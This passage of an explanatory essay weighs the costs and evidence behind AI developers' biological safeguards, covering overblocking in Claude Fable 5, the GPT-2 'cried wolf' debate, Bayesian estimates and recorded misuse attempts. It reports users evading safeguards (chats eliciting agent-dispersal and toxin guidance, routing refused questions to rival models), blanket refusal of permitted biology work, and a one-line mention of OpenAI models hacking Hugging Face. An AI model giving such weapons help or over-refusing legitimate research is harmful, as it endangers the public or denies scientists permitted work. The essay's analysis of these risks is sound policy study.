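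Developers know about this problem. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* states that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced" unless the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that other organisations might not take the same precautions. When three leading developers added biological safeguards within ten weeks, each company's safeguards became more useful because attackers had fewer good alternatives. Most of the benefit disappears once an equally capable open model appears. If that takes six months, the safeguards in the first example are worth about $500 million in total.

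### What do the safeguards cost?

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had applied ASL-3 at "reasonable costs" to the company, and its activation report described the extra computing as "moderate". Karnofsky lists less obvious burdens, including staff time spent fitting the classifiers into products, handling customers' complaints, judging requests for exemptions and checking that partner companies run the same filters. Although he helped invent this kind of policy and believes in it, he is "pretty uncertain" that making the model resistant to jailbreaks was worth all this effort. He does think it showed that the policy can get a company to do difficult things.

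The burden on outsiders could be larger. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is the clearest example of overblocking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a query, the system passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users but chose it because narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

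In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut these switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results and symptoms, but the system still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Useful and dangerous work can be hard to tell apart. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

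The published figures don't show how much good research the filters stop. An 85% fall in switches, for example, doesn't show how many switches involved legitimate questions before or after the fall. Google DeepMind found that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro for following instructions safely. That test covered all subjects, so it can't isolate the effect of biological safeguards. *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted version, which helps large laboratories more than independent scientists.

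These costs belong in C along with the company's own expenses. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used for D, $1 billion equals about 114 lives. If the filters delayed medical research enough to cause more than that many deaths each year, they would fail the test in the first example. A narrow filter on weapons questions probably passes, because few researchers need the answers. A block on nearly all biology is much less certain to pass. Users could still ask Opus 5, though, so the loss is only the difference between the two models. Fable 5's defenders can also use a higher p, because Anthropic's tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant help. If p is close to 100%, the same calculation would justify ten times the cost.

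### Do safeguards protect the company's own interests?

A safeguard can also hurt a developer's rivals. Anthropic restricted the use of Fable 5 for developing frontier language models, and users could not at first see when the restrictions applied. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic defended the policy as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The company later agreed to make the restrictions visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", but warned that users might see more false alarms. A company that limits what its customers can learn about building AI is protecting its own business, even if it also has other aims.

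The biological filters are harder to explain this way. They annoy paying customers, use computing power and give competitors an opening. The company bears much of this burden, while nearly all the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk. Self-interest should therefore usually lead a developer to do too little, a concern Obsolete raised when Anthropic dropped its promise about ASL-4. The exceptions are safeguards that restrict competitors or help the company's reputation, and outsiders should ask for more evidence for those.

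### Has anyone relaxed a safeguard?

The accelerationists' best objection is that the burden of proof may be impossible to meet, so safeguards adopted because of doubt could last indefinitely if only certainty can end them. Anthropic applies safeguards when it can't show that a model is safe, but its policy announcement describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which it can't show that the risk is high either. Karnofsky wrote that, more than nine months after Anthropic activated its safeguards, the company still lacked "compelling evidence" of high risk, despite having supported a large trial.

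Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the threshold. It also found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the warning level for these weapons. The company still kept its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

An accelerationist could fairly object that the company kept responding to a false alarm. But Google DeepMind had revised its framework in September to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to a model's ability alone. The assessment of Gemini 3 Pro may therefore be reassuring partly because the standard changed. The company also considered early results from Active Site's trial, which had included Gemini 2.5 Pro, so laboratory evidence had some influence on its judgement.

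In 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filters because it had learned to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones, not because it had found the model less dangerous. That year it also rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers only models that can stand in for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. No developer appears to have lifted a biological safeguard because a model proved less dangerous than feared.

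For its lower threshold, Anthropic went from being unsure whether its models were dangerous to judging that one was. In June 2026 it wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known weapons, and by September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had the ability. Although this doesn't show that Opus 4 had the ability 16 months earlier, Anthropic had been running and repairing its classifiers for more than a year when it reached a model it believed to be dangerous.

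Righetti advises companies to think ahead about which trial results should make them apply safeguards, and they could do the same for removing safeguards. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic raised the possibility of removing Opus 4's protections but did not say what result would be enough. If a company stated in advance how small the gain in a laboratory trial would have to be for it to remove its safeguards, critics could hold it to its word that they are provisional.

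## Does the absence of harm show that developers cried wolf?

In the eighteen months since Anthropic put stronger biological safeguards on Claude Opus 4, no one has reported an epidemic that began with a chatbot's help. Accelerationists see this as part of a pattern in which AI developers have warned about their own models since 2019 and the disasters have not come. They argue that the next warning therefore deserves less belief.

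The objection has some merit, because people who repeatedly make confident predictions that fail should lose credibility. How much it counts against capability thresholds depends on what the developers predicted and on how much evidence a period without harm provides about a rare event.

### GPT-2, the standard example

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model because it feared malicious use, and would release only a much smaller version. It listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts, and spam and phishing. None of these was a catastrophe on the scale that thresholds now address. GPT-2 was also weak by later standards. OpenAI usually needed a few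 tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, was among those who called the decision an irresponsible publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

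OpenAI called its decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which argued for releasing the model, also noted OpenAI's uncertainty.

The company then published larger versions in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this staged release gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits at each size. In August, OpenAI wrote that misuse of the version it had just released could change its plan to publish the full model. It published the full model in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But readers found the full model's text only slightly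 more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10).

Clark (2024), who was OpenAI's policy director during the episode, wrote in *Import AI 375* that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out far later, and with less effect than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use was probably filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not foreseen.

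More of the predicted misuse has appeared since. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes a dating scam run with ChatGPT that OpenAI estimated was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. OpenAI also described a large covert influence campaign linked to Chinese law enforcement that same month. That case fits the 2019 list less well, because ChatGPT refused to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister and the user mainly had it edit progress reports.

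Clark concluded that people like him had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of misuse. He also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had backfired by provoking other groups to build and release similar models. OpenAI could not have kept such models scarce for long anyway, because the cost of training one fell, by his rough figures, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250 five years later.

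Clark and Dario Amodei both co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later helped to found Anthropic, so critics can reasonably cite the episode against Anthropic's judgement as well as OpenAI's. Being right about the kind of misuse but years too early is a serious weakness for anyone setting thresholds, because a threshold determines when safeguards are required.

### What counts as a false alarm?

Critics use "false alarm" to describe failed predictions, precautions against dangers that nobody called certain, and warnings of harms that somebody then prevented. Identifying each kind requires different records.

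To show that a prediction failed, critics need to know what someone expected, by when and with what probability. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No such attack had reached a catastrophic scale by 2010, but one miss at 50% is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. Ten independent 50% forecasts that all failed would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that happening if the forecasts were accurate is about 0.1%. If each had been a warning of a 10% risk, the chance that none came true would be about 35%. Developers rarely attach probabilities to their warnings, so critics usually can't score them this way.

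Some forecasts are also hard to score because the forecaster's own company decides whether they come true. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, predicted that some successors to its o3 model would reach the High biological threshold, as Fortune (2025) reported. He was technically right a month later, when OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution and applied the corresponding safeguards.

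Critics sometimes cite failed predictions that AI developers did not make. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram recounts that Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, answered the warnings about Claude Mythos Preview with quotations from 1995 about SATAN, a tool for finding weaknesses in computer networks. One person had compared its release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Wales noted that none of the predicted disasters followed. The SATAN warnings are a good example of a failed alarm in computer security, but they concerned a different tool, so they are weak evidence about how well AI developers judge their own models.

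A precaution, unlike a prediction, can be right even if the danger turns out not to be real. If a company is right to guard against a danger that has a 1% chance of being real, the safeguard will prove unnecessary 99 times in 100. Judging the decision requires a record of the company's reasons and doubts, and of the safeguard's drawbacks, at the time. OpenAI recorded its doubts about GPT-2, and Anthropic did the same when it activated safeguards for Opus 4, so neither decision was a failed prediction. But a company that describes every warning as a precaution can never be shown to be wrong, so it should also state how likely it thinks the danger is.

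Preventing a harm can also make the warning look unfounded. Programmers spent years repairing date-handling software before 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded there had never been a problem. A developer who claims to have prevented something similar needs evidence of attempts that its safeguards stopped, or a comparison with places that had no safeguards. The history of GPT-2 does not support such a claim. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, yet most of the feared misuse did not appear until much better models existed, so OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing it probably prevented very little.

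### How much can 18 quiet months reveal?

Righetti's estimates let readers work out how much the lack of an epidemic should change anyone's mind. He puts the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic at 0.15% today, and at about 1.0% if AI crossed his thresholds and nobody added safeguards.

If a model is that dangerous, the chance of 18 months without an attack is 0.99¹·⁵, or about 98.5%. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.9985¹·⁵, or about 99.8%. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the model is dangerous at 98.5 ÷ (98.5 + 99.8), or about 49.7%. At this rate, it would take nearly 130 years without an attack to lower that estimate to 25%.

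Safeguards make the absence of harm even less informative. If they prevent half of the added risk, the annual chance of harm with a dangerous model falls to 0.575%, and a quiet period lowers belief in the danger only to 49.8%. If they prevent all of the added risk, a quiet period provides no information about the model.

The same method gives very different answers for more frequent events.

| Event that did not happen | Chance of 18 quiet months if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is harmless | Belief in danger afterwards, starting from 50% |
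|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic attack, no added safeguards | 98.5% | 99.8% | 49.7% |
| Epidemic attack, safeguards prevent half of the added risk | 99.1% | 99.8% | 49.8% |
| Discovery of a serious attempt to make an epidemic virus | 46% | 67% | 40% |
| Major data theft using AI | 5% | 74% | 6% |

The third row uses Righetti's rates for how many people would try, which imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or about 5.2 if AI encourages more people. It also relies on a guess that investigators discover and publicise one attempt in ten. Even so, a lack of discovered attempts would be far more informative than a lack of epidemics. This supports the accelerationists' argument that failed plots should appear before successful ones.

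The last row is an invented example in which a dangerous model leads to an average of two major data thefts a year and a harmless one leads to one every five years. At those rates, 18 months without a theft would nearly settle which kind of model it was. But attackers have already stolen large amounts of data with Claude's help, so critics who say that nothing has happened are wrong about cybercrime. They are right about epidemics, but the absence of one so far shows very little about whether the models are dangerous.

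### What could count against the threat models?

Critics can reasonably reply to this calculation that if no plausible period without harm could weaken a claim, the people making it must name other evidence that could.

Uplift trials are one such test. Active Site's trial did not find the large practical advantage that many experts expected mid-2025 models to give beginners, which is evidence against the threat model in which novices rely on AI.

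Another test is to look for people trying to misuse AI, but reporters and researchers have often shown instead that a model will answer dangerous questions. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied chats for The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). In them, ChatGPT explained how to spread a biological agent from a weather balloon, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. The chats are useful evidence of weak safeguards, but Esvelt is an expert with no wish to hurt anyone, so they don't show whether a real attacker would ask such questions or benefit from the answers.

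### Who has tried to misuse AI for biology?

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on requests that OpenAI had found among its users since mid-2025. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

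These numbers can't show how many people were dangerous. A few hundred people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and the count covers ordinary poisons as well as biological weapons. Some may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the filters. The Journal also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, even though employees kept finding worrying answers.

The case closest to an actual attack is the 2025 arrest of a physician in Gujarat, India, described in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Police accused him of preparing an Islamic State attack and trying to make the poison ricin. An investigator said he had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI search. If the accusation is true, at least one would-be attacker has turned to chatbots for help. But the case is better evidence of intent than of uplift, because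 ricin cannot cause an epidemic, a physician is not a novice in the usual sense, and people were making ricin long before chatbots existed.

Anthropic published the most detailed record in September 2026. It described five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could also support weapons work. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on users from certain countries.

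One case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request to help write a grant application. The researchers proposed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus at a military research institute, in ways that would affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and used a competitor's model for sensitive questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

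In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher on its weakest models, which mostly helped with data analysis and study design. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a third user's entire grant application for research on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the classifiers let most of that work through too, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

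Anthropic wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm", since the same experiments can lead to vaccines and treatments. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. But in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The evidence Anthropic published does not support a description that definite.

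Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it regards as adversaries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. This helps put the five cases in proportion, but a search of state institutions would not find a lone attacker working at home.

Together, these records refute the claim that nobody would want AI's help with dangerous biology. But they fit the novice threat model poorly, because Anthropic's cases all involved working scientists, most of whom apparently had institutional support. They are more relevant to the thresholds about helping experts. Even so, the scientists might have done much the same research without Claude, and Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

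Developers could make this a fairer test by also publishing the searches that find nothing. If a company looked for lone attackers every quarter and published its method and results, a long run of empty searches would count against the novice threat model. A report of only the most notable cases can never do that. The evidence would still be incomplete because, as Mishcon de Reya points out, skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. The chikungunya platform shows that some users already switch.

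### What has happened with open models?

Users can remove the safeguards from open models, which makes these models a useful comparison. In 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued that several models could already guide someone through making a dangerous virus, including Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since July 2024. If they were right, a dangerous model without enforceable safeguards has been available for more than two years, and no known epidemic has resulted.

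This proves little, because by the same calculation, with Righetti's rates, those 28 months would reduce a 50% belief in the danger only to about 49.5%. But the comparison does rule out one excuse, since a developer's own filters cannot explain why people using someone else's model have caused no harm.

The comparison will become more useful as open models improve. AISI estimates that they are less than a year behind the best closed models. If that also holds for biology, open models had reached the level of Claude Opus 4 by May 2026. If they keep improving and police, hospitals and DNA suppliers see no increase in attempts, the novice threat model will look weaker. Those outside records matter because nobody can log what people do with a model on their own computers.

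What happened after GPT-2 should make accelerationists careful about concluding early that developers cried wolf. Clark wrote that OpenAI had imagined misuse by organisations as skilled as itself, though few such organisations exist. Misuse grew only once simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let ordinary people use the models. A few years without harm from open models could therefore mean either that the danger is small or that few potential attackers find the models easy to use yet.

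### Do repeated warnings wear out public trust?

Even a justified precaution could do harm if it leads people to ignore later warnings. No published study appears to have measured whether AI developers' warnings have this effect, so the evidence is mainly how people reacted to particular warnings.

The public has paid more attention to recent warnings than to earlier ones. According to Fortune (2026), when Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in May 2023, there was no public backlash against AI to amplify his warning. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, much of the public saw it as internal company drama. News of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 spread much further, which Fortune attributes partly to growing opposition to data centres. Warning fatigue would have produced the opposite trend. But people can pay attention to a warning without believing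 it, and they may trust a researcher who resigns more than a company that is selling the model it warns about.

Old warnings have made some people who follow AI closely less trusting of developers. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, John Thickstun cited the company's precaution with GPT-2 seven years earlier as a reason to distrust its account of the hack, according to AInauten's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*. But distrust does not always stop people from listening. David Sacks took the warning about Mythos Preview seriously despite his long-standing complaints about Anthropic.

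Clark thought OpenAI could have earned more trust in 2019 by supporting each of its warnings with an experiment. It had run a study comparing synthetic news articles with real ones, which he believed helped ground the debate, but it had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.
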